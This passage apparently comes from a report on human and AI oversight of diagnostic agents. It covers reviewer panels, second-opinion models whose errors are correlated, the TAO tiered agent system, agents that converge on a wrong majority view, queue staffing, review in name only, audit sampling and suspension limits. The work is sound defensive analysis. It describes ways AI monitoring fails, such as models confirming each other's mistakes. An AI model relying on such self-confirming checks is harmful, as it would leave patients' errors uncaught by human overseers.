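
The ranges depend on which two specialists took part, and the choice mattered a great deal for macular degeneration. The disease was present in 14.2% of the photographs, but one specialist flagged 17.4% and another flagged 7.8%. Working with the AI, the best pair of specialists found 95.0% of cases and the worst pair found 84.2%. Three specialists without AI found 84.5%.

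In *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, a Danish simulation, second readers were more experienced and more accurate than first readers. The paper therefore predicted that the programme would find fewer cancers if AI replaced the second reader. Replacing the more expensive reader with AI may save money but also remove the more accurate reader.

Baek and colleagues conclude that arbitration can correct an AI's errors only when the human readers don't share them. Some evidence from mammography suggests that readers do share them. A Dutch team had radiologists read only the mammograms the AI was uncertain about, which cut their workload by 38% without changing recalls or cancer detection. But Allegretto reports in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* that radiologists also made more mistakes on those mammograms. An agent that escalates its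 hardest cases should therefore send them to its best reviewers.

### Applying this to a diagnostic agent

The finding most likely to carry over to diagnostic agents is that reviewers discount alarms raised only by the AI. Panels in London and Stockholm dismissed most of these alarms, with good reason, since most were false. A reviewer who sees an agent suggest a blood clot for the thirtieth time that day may also dismiss it. One answer is to adapt MASAI's rule for the top 1%, so that when an agent flags a dangerous condition with high confidence, the patient gets the test unless the reviewer can give a specific reason why the agent is wrong.

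An agent could also give reviewers more than a box on an image. It could name the symptom that led it to flag the case and the test that would confirm or rule out the disease. The London panels had no such information, and it is unknown whether it would have helped them catch any of the 93 cancers.

The London study found those cancers only because its researchers followed the women for 39 months. An agent's operator could similarly record every alarm that a reviewer dismisses and check a few weeks or months later what the patient turned out to have. Otherwise, alarms that were wrongly dismissed would look like false alarms.

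Thresholds also need retesting wherever an agent is deployed. VUNO's software was set to catch 99% of cases, but in Seoul it caught only about 93% of cases of macular degeneration or diabetic retinopathy. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) reports that when Google's AI ran in the background at 12 British screening sites, current mammograms differed from the historical ones it had been trained on. The developers had to adjust the threshold during the study.

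The reassuring overall results carry over much less well to AI agents that diagnose patients. Screening programmes invite people without symptoms, so a few days' wait for arbitration does little harm. In Google's test, the first human reading took more than two days, which is too long for a patient with a possible clot. A biopsy can also usually confirm a suspected cancer, but many of an agent's everyday diagnoses, such as viral pleurisy, may never be confirmed.

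At least one person read every mammogram in MASAI, PRAIM and the London study, so none of them tested an autonomous AI. The closest evidence is a ScreenTrustCAD calculation in which the AI reads alone and radiologists discuss only the mammograms it flags. This approach would have found 246 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists, and cut recalls by 47%. No one would have looked at the 94% of mammograms that the AI didn't flag. Dembrower and colleagues say that before any programme considers this, someone would have to take account of each woman's earlier images, current symptoms and medical history, none of which the AI used.

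## Can a second AI give the second opinion?

If nobody has time to review the cases an AI has cleared, an operator could have another AI review them. Ploug and Holm argue that patients have a right to a second opinion on an AI diagnosis, and they think another AI could provide it. They suggest letting patients choose between an AI and a physician, and add that the evidence may eventually favour offering only the AI.

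One of their reasons is that competition between makers of diagnostic systems could make an AI's opinion cheap. They also expect independent physicians to become harder to find as more doctors rely on AI. And if AI becomes much more accurate than doctors, a doctor would be the less reliable checker.

Speed is a further advantage in urgent care. A second agent could assess the woman with the pain in her side while she is still on her phone.

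Ploug and Holm's main condition is that the second AI must be "wholly independent" of the first. This requires a substantially different model, but they don't say how different it must be, and they call for research on the question.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Different models share many of their mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from a general knowledge test. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions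 that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. A hospital that buys models from two companies therefore can't assume that the second model's opinion is independent of the first's.

Medical questions show the same pattern. In *Comparative performance of DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 on China’s National Medical Licensing Examination*, R1 got 999 questions wrong, and V3 answered only 28% of those correctly. However, two models from the same company are a poor choice for a second opinion. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* reports that whenever two or more models got a question wrong, they all gave the same wrong answer, but that finding rests on only five questions.

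*ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven commercial and open systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on 32 real cases. Most were orthopaedic cases with scans, and experts had picked the cases because they expected AI to get them wrong. All seven systems failed 11 of the cases. If each system had failed at the same rate but independently of the others, all seven would have failed about six. On one hip X-ray, all seven missed the same second fracture. But the systems passed only 21% of cases on average, so they would have failed many of the same cases anyway. Two systems either both passed or both failed a case 74% of the time, not far above the 67% expected by chance.

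Using many models helps more than using two. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that for each of 130 graduate-level science questions, at least one of 52 models gave the right answer. But an operator with 52 answers would still have to work out which one to believe.

### How correlation shrinks the benefit

Suppose an agent decides whether each of 1,000 patients needs to see a doctor today, and is wrong about 100 of them. A second model with the same error rate, *m*, assesses the same patients. The formula given earlier for errors that an agent and a reader share, with ρ as the correlation, then simplifies to:

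P(both wrong) = *m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*)

On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers are always the same answer, so nobody would notice these cases.

| Correlation (ρ) | Both wrong | Agent's errors exposed | Disagreements to review | Error rate when both agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 180 | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 28 | 72 | 144 | 3.3% |
| 0.7 | 73 | 27 | 54 | 7.7% |

With independent errors, the second model would expose 90 of the agent's 100 mistakes. With a correlation of 0.7, it would expose 27, which is close to the percentage of the questions R1 got wrong that V3 got right. Agreement would then be only weak evidence that an answer was right, because 7.7% of the agreed answers would be wrong, compared with 10% for the agent alone. The agreement rate would also rise from 82% to about 95%, which an operator who tracked only that rate would mistake for an improvement.

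Nobody has established the right value of ρ for diagnostic agents. The closest estimate comes from forecasting, where *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Even a very different model can't make up for a fact missing from the first agent's notes, such as the woman taking a contraceptive pill, if it reads only those notes.

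### Tiered Agentic Oversight

Some researchers have built whole teams of AI reviewers. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, organised theirs like the staff of a hospital, with language models playing nurses, physicians and specialists. Their system, TAO, handles a case as follows:

1. A recruiting agent reads the case and lists the expertise it needs, such as a pharmacist or a cardiologist.
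2. A routing agent assigns these experts to tiers. Tier 1 has up to three agents for initial screening, tier 2 has up to two for specialist review, and tier 3 has one for the hardest cases.
3. Each agent in the lowest tier rates the risk from "low" to "critical", states its confidence, explains its reasoning and says whether to escalate. Agents in the same tier can discuss the case.
4. If any agent wants to escalate, or the tier decides to as a group, the next tier can accept or reject the case. Tier 2 accepted 85% of the cases sent to it, and tier 3 accepted 70%.
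5. A final agent reads all the opinions and discussions, then settles on a risk level and a recommendation.

TAO can also escalate a case to a human, mostly when it rates the risk as high or critical. The agents decide whether to escalate based on the circumstances rather than a fixed numerical threshold.

TAO's team of agents scored higher than single models and other groups of agents on at least four of five safety tests. The tests covered matters such as refusing unethical requests and resisting misleading images, and none measured diagnosis. Even the "medical triage" test, where TAO scored 62.0% and the next best method 57.1%, checked whether the system's choices followed a given ethical principle, such as fairness. On a small sample, TAO cost roughly a tenth of a cent and took about 19 seconds per case, which would be fast enough for urgent care.

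Six doctors then worked through 20 triage scenarios. TAO alone got 8 right (40%), and the doctors averaged 51.8%. With the doctors' feedback, TAO got 12 right (60%), and the feedback never changed a correct answer to a wrong one. The four-case improvement is encouraging but small. The doctors agreed moderately well on whether a case had needed a human, but hardly at all on whether TAO's recommendations were appropriate.

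TAO's agents tended to be more confident when they asked for a human than when they didn't. This makes sense because the score measures their confidence in the risk rating, though Kim, Jeong and colleagues call the result counterintuitive. An agent that is 95% sure a patient is in danger has a good reason to call a doctor. An operator who escalated only low-confidence cases would miss these patients.

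If all of TAO's agents were confident that the woman with the pain in her side was at low risk, none of them would have a reason to escalate her case. Kim, Jeong and colleagues warn that their agents may make correlated errors, especially when they run on the same underlying model.

### When agents argue about a diagnosis

Many medical systems have their agents debate a case, as MAI-DxO's simulated panel does. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined six such systems across 14,400 test cases, using an AI auditor. When the researchers checked the auditor against medical experts, it flagged slightly too many problems. In 98% of cases, agents repeated their initial views instead of going back to the evidence. In 5.1%, the group overruled a minority that was right.

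In one of these cases, a radiology agent saw that the fluid-filled spaces in a patient's brain were enlarged. Two other agents thought the spaces looked normal, and the final answer followed the majority. In another case, an agent picked the right answer about a tissue specimen but mistook the specimen's label for a surgical clamp. The agents built on this mistake in their discussion until they all agreed on a wrong answer.

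*Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (Nguyen Van, Kieu Thi Thu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI agents switch to the majority's answer. Three agents answered medical exam questions separately, read a summary of all three analyses and voted again. An agent that had disagreed with the other two switched to their answer nearly as often when it had been right (59% to 72% of cases) as when it had been wrong (63% to 78%).

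Using three different models didn't solve the problem. Before the discussion, they were unanimous on 39.6% of questions and unanimously wrong on 5.4%. Afterwards, those figures rose to 78.9% and 20.9%. Nguyen Van and colleagues therefore recommend using the votes cast before any discussion to decide which cases go to a clinician. Even that would have worked poorly here, because 60% of the questions would have gone to clinicians and about one in seven of the remaining answers would still have been wrong. These models were fairly small, though, so stronger ones may do better.

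Criticism seems to work better when it brings in new evidence. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, had one small model answer each medical exam question eight times. The model gave the same answer all eight times on 746 questions, and 100 of those answers were wrong. The researchers then had it search for evidence against its answer and reconsider. Across their tests, wrong answers changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the time and right ones 3.3% to 5.5%.

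Even so, an operator shouldn't simply accept the changed answer. At the most favourable of these rates, accepting every change across those 746 questions would overturn about 27 wrong answers and 21 right ones. At the least favourable, it would overturn 14 wrong answers and 36 right ones. A changed answer is a good reason to call a clinician, who can find out which answer is correct.

### What a physician can add

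Much of the case against relying on an AI comes from Ploug and Holm's own account of what physicians do. A physician who gives a second opinion may examine the patient or order new tests.

A physician can also give reasons and respond when the patient questions them. Ploug and Holm describe explaining a diagnosis as a moral act, because the doctor has to judge what each patient understands, what makes her vulnerable and what she needs to know to make a choice. They expect AI to overtake doctors at diagnosis in some fields long before it can explain a diagnosis in this way. Language models now produce fluent explanations, but these may have little to do with how the models reached their answers.

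Accountability is another problem, because Kempt and Nagel's objection that an AI can't take responsibility for a diagnosis applies equally to a second AI. If two agents wrongly tell a woman to stay at home, their makers may have to pay damages, but no clinician has decided that she doesn't need a scan.

Not every human reviewer offers these advantages, since a doctor who reviews cases remotely can't examine the patient either. Examination is the most important advantage for accuracy because it brings in evidence that neither AI had. Doctors also make mistakes for reasons that models don't share. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a survey of 6,695 physicians in which those with burnout or fatigue were more likely to report a major error. Fatigue may lead a doctor to miss a clot, but it doesn't make her especially likely to miss the same clots as the agent.

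### Letting a second AI add cases but not remove them

An operator can safely use a second AI to send more cases to clinicians. If the second AI disagrees with the agent about a dangerous disease or about how urgent a case is, a clinician should look at the case. In the example with a correlation of 0.7, these disagreements expose only 27 of the agent's 100 errors, but clinicians need to review just 54 cases to find them. Few other triggers would find as many errors per review, and the extra computing costs very little.

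Agreement between the two AIs shouldn't remove a case from the clinicians' queue. A patient who has asked for a person, or who has a danger sign, should reach a clinician however many models find nothing wrong. Agreement may be enough for a low-stakes conclusion that nobody has questioned, such as mild eczema. Where there is no clinician, a second AI is better than no check, but the patient should know that no person has looked at her case.

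The second agent should question the patient itself instead of reading the first agent's summary, and commit to an answer before it sees the first diagnosis. It might then ask the woman about her medicines, though the models in CARE-Bench usually did not.

The most accurate model may not give the best second opinion. In an example from *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), a mixed group of models with an average accuracy of 72% answered a medical question correctly, while a group averaging 81% got it wrong because nearly all of its GPT models made the same error. An operator should therefore test each candidate on cases its own agent got wrong and cases it got right, to see which candidate catches the most errors without raising too many false alarms.

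## How many reviewers are needed, and how can an operator tell that the route works?

Every case that a trigger, a worried patient or a second AI sends to review takes a clinician's time. Suppose an agent reaches 2,000 conclusions a day and passes 8% of them to reviewers. At 10 minutes each, those 160 reviews take about 27 hours. A clinician who reviews for six hours of an eight-hour shift, and spends the rest on breaks, handovers and notes, gets through 36 cases. The operator therefore needs about five clinicians every day of the week.

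The 8% may well be too low. On NHS 111, England's phone line for urgent medical problems, call handlers start the triage and pass some callers to a clinician. NHS England's *NHS 111 and Integrated Urgent Care 2025/26* (2026) reports that clinicians and clinical advisers assessed about 21,500 calls a day, or 45% of triaged calls. This evidence is indirect because people do the triage, but an agent that escalated 45% of its 2,000 conclusions would need 150 hours of review a day.

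### Why reviewers need spare time

An operator that paid for exactly 27 hours would leave patients waiting far too long, because cases don't arrive neatly every ten minutes. Suppose a single reviewer handles 6 cases an hour on average and takes them in order. Cases arrive at random, and review times also vary at random, with many short reviews and a few very long ones (an exponential distribution). If ρ is the share of the reviewer's time that is in use, the average wait before a review starts is:

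wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × average review time

| Cases arriving per hour | Share of time in use (ρ) | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 10 minutes |
| 4 | 67% | 20 minutes |
| 5 | 83% | 50 minutes |
| 5.5 | 92% | 110 minutes |
| 5.9 | 98% | almost 10 hours |

Going from 5 cases an hour to 5.5 more than doubles the average wait. Some patients also wait much longer than the average. At 5 cases an hour, 11% wait more than two hours.

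*Queue & AI* (2026), which models people checking AI's work, also multiplies the wait by (1 + *c*²)/2, where *c* is the standard deviation of review times divided by their average. In the table, *c* is 1, so this factor doesn't change the waits. If every review took exactly 10 minutes, *c* would be 0 and all the waits would halve.

Sharing a queue also shortens waits. When two reviewers have separate queues of 5 cases an hour each, patients wait an average of 50 minutes. If the reviewers share one queue of 10 an hour, the wait falls to 23 minutes, because no patient waits for one reviewer while the other is free. An operator can also have the single reviewer always take urgent cases next. If one case in five is urgent, urgent patients then wait 10 minutes on average and everyone else waits 60.

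Spread evenly over 24 hours, the 160 daily cases come to 6.7 an hour. With one reviewer on duty at all times, the backlog would grow by 16 cases a day. With two, the average wait would be under 5 minutes, and 93% of patients would reach a reviewer within 20 minutes. The operator would pay for 48 reviewer hours a day to get 27 hours of review, but reviewers can spend quiet spells on the audits described later in this section. The operator would still need a third reviewer at busy times. If 11 cases an hour kept arriving, adding a third reviewer would cut the average wait from 53 minutes to 3.

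A busy service can slow down quickly. NHS 111 calls rose 5% between June 2025 and June 2026, and the share that staff answered within 60 seconds fell from 86.8% to 75.0%, according to NHS England's *Integrated Urgent Care, England Aggregate Data Collection, June 2026* (2026). Call volume can't fully explain the drop, because May 2026 was busier than June and staff still answered 79.8% of calls in time.

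### When there are too few reviewers

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, derive the best policy for an AI that escalates cases to a limited team of experts. The threshold for escalation should rise as the queue grows, because each new case delays everyone behind it. It should fall when the AI becomes less reliable, as long as the added risk of errors outweighs the added delay. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) proposes a similar approach for conformal prediction, in which the system escalates less when reviewers are short of time and accepts a higher error rate. The mathematical guarantee on errors still holds, but only at that higher rate.

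This could mean that a clinician reviews the same symptoms at three in the afternoon but not at seven in the evening. That may be acceptable for a mild rash. But if there are danger signs, the case is outside the agent's scope or the patient asks for a review, a clinician should review the case however long the queue is.

Wang and Rachev also recognise that some cases are too risky to leave to the AI. If those cases alone exceed the team's capacity, no threshold is both safe and workable, and the operator has to hire reviewers or turn patients away. But their test compares capacity with the long-run average workload, which is too lenient for medicine. Suppose two reviewers on duty at all times can handle 288 cases a day. An agent normally escalates 160, but needs to escalate 400 on the 10% of days when a faulty update has made it unreliable. The average is 184, which is within capacity, but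 five bad days in a row would leave 560 patients waiting. An operator needs standby reviewers for such days, or a way to take fewer patients.

The model doesn't account for reviewers getting tired or making mistakes. In practice, reviewers are tempted to rush when the queue grows. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) would cap the total time they spend, for example at 100 hours a week, so that a surge in cases lengthens the queue instead of shortening each review. This protects the quality of the reviews, but a patient with chest pain can't wait longer.

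### What happens to the patient meanwhile

*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, treats a human review as too slow if the expected wait is longer than the time in which someone could still undo the action. If no reviewer can respond in that time, the system treats the action as denied. That default is sensible for a new prescription, but it is dangerous when the action is calling an ambulance. A diagnostic agent should let protective steps go ahead and hold back anything that would reassure the patient or commit her to a course of action. The times in this table are suggestions.

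| Situation | What the agent holds back | What goes ahead | If no reviewer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of an emergency, such as a drooping face | Any reassurance | An ambulance, immediately | The ambulance comes anyway |
| A possibly dangerous condition in a stable patient | The diagnosis, the advice to wait and the letter to her doctor | Simple pain relief and a list of danger signs | A second reviewer gets the case after 10 minutes, and the patient goes to hospital after 20 |
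| A minor problem, such as a mild rash | New prescriptions | Her usual medicines and simple self-care | A second reviewer gets the case after four hours, and someone phones her by the next morning |

The 20-minute figure comes from NHS 111, where it is the limit for callers who need to speak to a clinician immediately. Limits for other callers are longer. NHS England's *Integrated urgent care key performance indicators 2025/26* sets a target for clinicians to meet the relevant limit at least 90% of the time.

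*Implementing UK Oncology Nursing Society–Informed Digital Symptom Triage With Episode-Based Review* gives response times from a smaller service where cancer patients report symptoms digitally. Clinicians reviewed 66 of 69 "red" alerts on the same day, and the median time to a first response was 47 minutes (range 12 minutes to 6 hours). All of those alerts arrived during weekday office hours, so an agent that works at night would need separate arrangements. Two other patients reported no serious symptoms in the morning but went to hospital later that day with new symptoms. Waiting patients therefore need to know what to do if they get worse.

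If the woman with the pain in her side asks for a review at 18:20, the screen could read: "A clinician will phone you by 18:40. Until then, please don't rely on our earlier assessment. If you faint, cough up blood or find it harder to breathe, call an ambulance now." If she closes the app, someone should phone her anyway. NHS England describes abandoned calls as an "unquantifiable clinical risk" because nobody has found out what the caller needed. In June 2026, callers abandoned 4.6% of calls to NHS 111, above the 3% limit.

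### Review in name only

The easiest way to shorten a queue is to let reviewers approve cases without reading them. The best-documented example comes from health insurance, and is indirect evidence because it concerns payment rather than diagnosis.

In 2023, ProPublica reported on internal records from Cigna, one of the largest American insurers. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 requests for payment and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An algorithm had flagged tests that didn't match the patient's diagnosis, and former employees said that doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Reviewing 300,000 requests at that speed takes about 100 hours, compared with 50,000 hours at 10 minutes each.

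Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care. Patients sued, arguing that their plans required a medical director to review such claims. On 31 March 2025, a federal court in California let a class action proceed, according to NFP (2025), an insurance broker. Courthouse News notes that a ruling at this stage doesn't decide whether the allegations are true.

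Few patients are likely to expose the problem by appealing. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% would. One patient who did appeal, a physician, challenged Cigna's refusal to cover a $350 blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but an independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. An operator should therefore send some of its contested cases to reviewers outside the company.

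Cigna gave its doctors monthly scorecards of how many cases they had cleared. An operator of a diagnostic agent should instead record review times to catch approvals that are too fast. If reading the transcript takes two minutes, a run of 20-second approvals means that the reviewer has too many cases or has stopped reading. A long review doesn't prove that she read carefully, since she may have left the screen open while she was away. The log should also show whether she opened the transcript or phoned the patient before deciding.

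### Why reviewed cases mislead

The cases that reviewers have already checked are a poor measure of the agent's overall accuracy. Triggers select those cases because they are doubtful, so the agent's error rate among them is unusually high, and they leave out the errors that nobody suspected.

Suppose the agent reaches 60,000 conclusions in a month. Reviewers check the 4,800 escalated ones and find that 960, or 20%, are wrong. The operator can't work out the agent's overall error rate from this review alone, because the 20% covers only escalated conclusions. The overall rate would be 1.6% if all the others were right. To estimate how many of the other 55,200 are wrong, the software picks 600 at random for reviewers to check. They find 12 errors, or 2%.

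| | Conclusions | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 4,800 | 960 | 20% |
| Not escalated (estimated from the sample) | 55,200 | about 1,100 | 2% |
| All | 60,000 | about 2,060 | 3.4% |

More than half of the agent's errors were in conclusions it never escalated. The estimate is rough, because 12 errors in 600 is consistent with a true rate of about 1.0% to 3.5%. The sample adds 20 reviews a day, which take a little over three hours.

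An operator can sample dangerous conditions more heavily if it corrects for this afterwards. If it checks one chest-pain case in 20 and one rash in 200, each chest-pain error in the sample stands for 20 and each rash error for 200.

The people who check the sample shouldn't rely on the agent's notes alone. They could phone each patient a week or two later to ask about anything missing from the record and find out the final diagnosis. Hospital records alone can be misleading because patients whom the agent reassures are less likely to have the test that would prove it wrong, a problem known as verification bias. If the agent sends nine patients with clots for a scan and sends a tenth home, the hospital may record only the nine clots that the agent caught.

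Another method is to work backwards from bad outcomes. In *Physiological deterioration prior to in-hospital cardiac arrest*, three clinicians independently examined patients' vital signs from the 24 hours before a cardiac arrest and judged who had needed an urgent assessment, without referring to the hospital's early warning score. Another check then showed whether the score had triggered one. An agent's operator could do the same for every patient who has an emergency admission within two weeks of being reassured. A review that started from triggered cases would miss these patients. Another hospital study, *A retrospective records review comparing the care of patients*, acknowledges this gap, since it left out patients who were unwell but whose warning score had not triggered.

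### Testing the reviewers and the request route

All these figures depend on reviewers recognising errors. An operator can measure how often they do by taking old cases with a confirmed diagnosis, adding a plausible mistake to each, and mixing them into the queue. The software intercepts reviewers' decisions on these cases so that they never reach a real patient. If one case in every 50 is planted, a service with 160 reviews a day would collect 40 results in just under two weeks.

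If reviewers catch 24 of the 40 planted errors, they find about 60% of errors, though the true figure could be anywhere from 43% to 75%. The 3.4% error rate in the table would then be too low, and the real rate might be closer to 5.7%. This correction is approximate because planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. The operator should also plant some correct conclusions that look suspicious, to learn how often reviewers replace them with wrong ones. Reviewers should know that the queue contains test cases, but not which cases they are.

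Comparing overturn rates between groups of patients can reveal problems that don't show up in the average. Suppose reviewers overturn 15% of conclusions about patients who use an interpreter and 8% of those about other patients. The agent may be worse at understanding patients who use an interpreter, or its triggers may escalate only their most doubtful cases. The operator can use the random sample to tell which. A low overturn rate can also be misleading, since reviewers may be putting less effort into that group's cases.

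Waiting times need the same comparison. *Equity at the point of care* illustrates this with made-up data on alerts for heavy bleeding after childbirth. Staff typically take 6 minutes to respond to alerts for women who came directly to the hospital and 14 minutes for women transferred from elsewhere. The gap is much wider among the slowest tenth of responses, which take at least 18 minutes for the first group and at least 42 for the second. The example also counts alerts that staff acknowledged but did not act on, which would look like successes if only response times were measured.

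Finally, the operator should test the request route with drills. A member of staff might call at three on a Sunday morning, posing as the woman's sister, and say only that she is still worried. Another might call as a pharmacist, or in a language that the reviewer on duty doesn't speak. The operator should time how long each caller takes to reach a clinician. It should also have the first reviewer deliberately not answer, to see what happens, and check whether a correction reaches everyone who received the original diagnosis.

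### What an overturned conclusion should change

When a reviewer overturns the agent's conclusion, someone first has to check whether the reviewer was right, ideally against the final diagnosis, and then find the cause of any error by the agent. If the agent never asked about medicines, its developers can add a required question the same day, and a trigger for chest pain in anyone who takes hormones. The operator should also search its records for other patients with chest pain whom the agent never asked about medicines, and contact them.

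Changes to the model itself should take longer. Dinc and Ardic want people to set policies in advance for how feedback updates the agent, because an agent that keeps modifying itself is harder to audit, and it is harder to hold anyone accountable for what it does. Before release, developers should test a new version on the cases the old one got wrong and on a random set that it got right, since fixing one error can cause another. They shouldn't train it only on overturned cases, because those cases don't represent ordinary patients. After each update, the operator should audit more cases for a while.

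### When to suspend the agent

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can modify or cancel the Doctronic pilot if it misses its safety benchmarks, according to News From The States. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement, either the office or the company can also end it at any time and for any reason. That gives the state plenty of power but doesn't fix an error rate at which it has to act. An operator should set its own limits before launch, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a bad month. For the agent in this example, it could suspend some or all of the agent's work if:

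- reviewers find 20 or more errors in the monthly sample of 600
- a patient dies or suffers serious harm and the agent's conclusion probably contributed, until someone has found the cause
- reviewers catch fewer than half of the planted errors
- fewer than 90% of urgent requests get an answer within 20 minutes for a whole week
- the log stops working, or the model's supplier changes the model without notice

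The limit of 20 errors allows for chance. The monthly sample would reach it in only about one month in 50 if the true error rate among unescalated conclusions stayed at 2%, and in about four months out of five if the rate doubled to 4%. A single serious error in a dangerous condition should be treated as reaching the limit, since 19 missed clots would be intolerable even though they fall below it.

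An operator can suspend an agent for only some kinds of cases. In line with Liu and Liu's proposal, an agent that handles chest pain badly might need a clinician's approval for those cases and continue to work alone on rashes. Requiring approval for every conclusion would be far harder, because reviewing 2,000 a day at 10 minutes each would take 333 hours, about twelve times the normal workload. The operator therefore needs an agreement with another service that can take its patients at short notice, and staff to phone everyone whose case was still open when the agent stopped.
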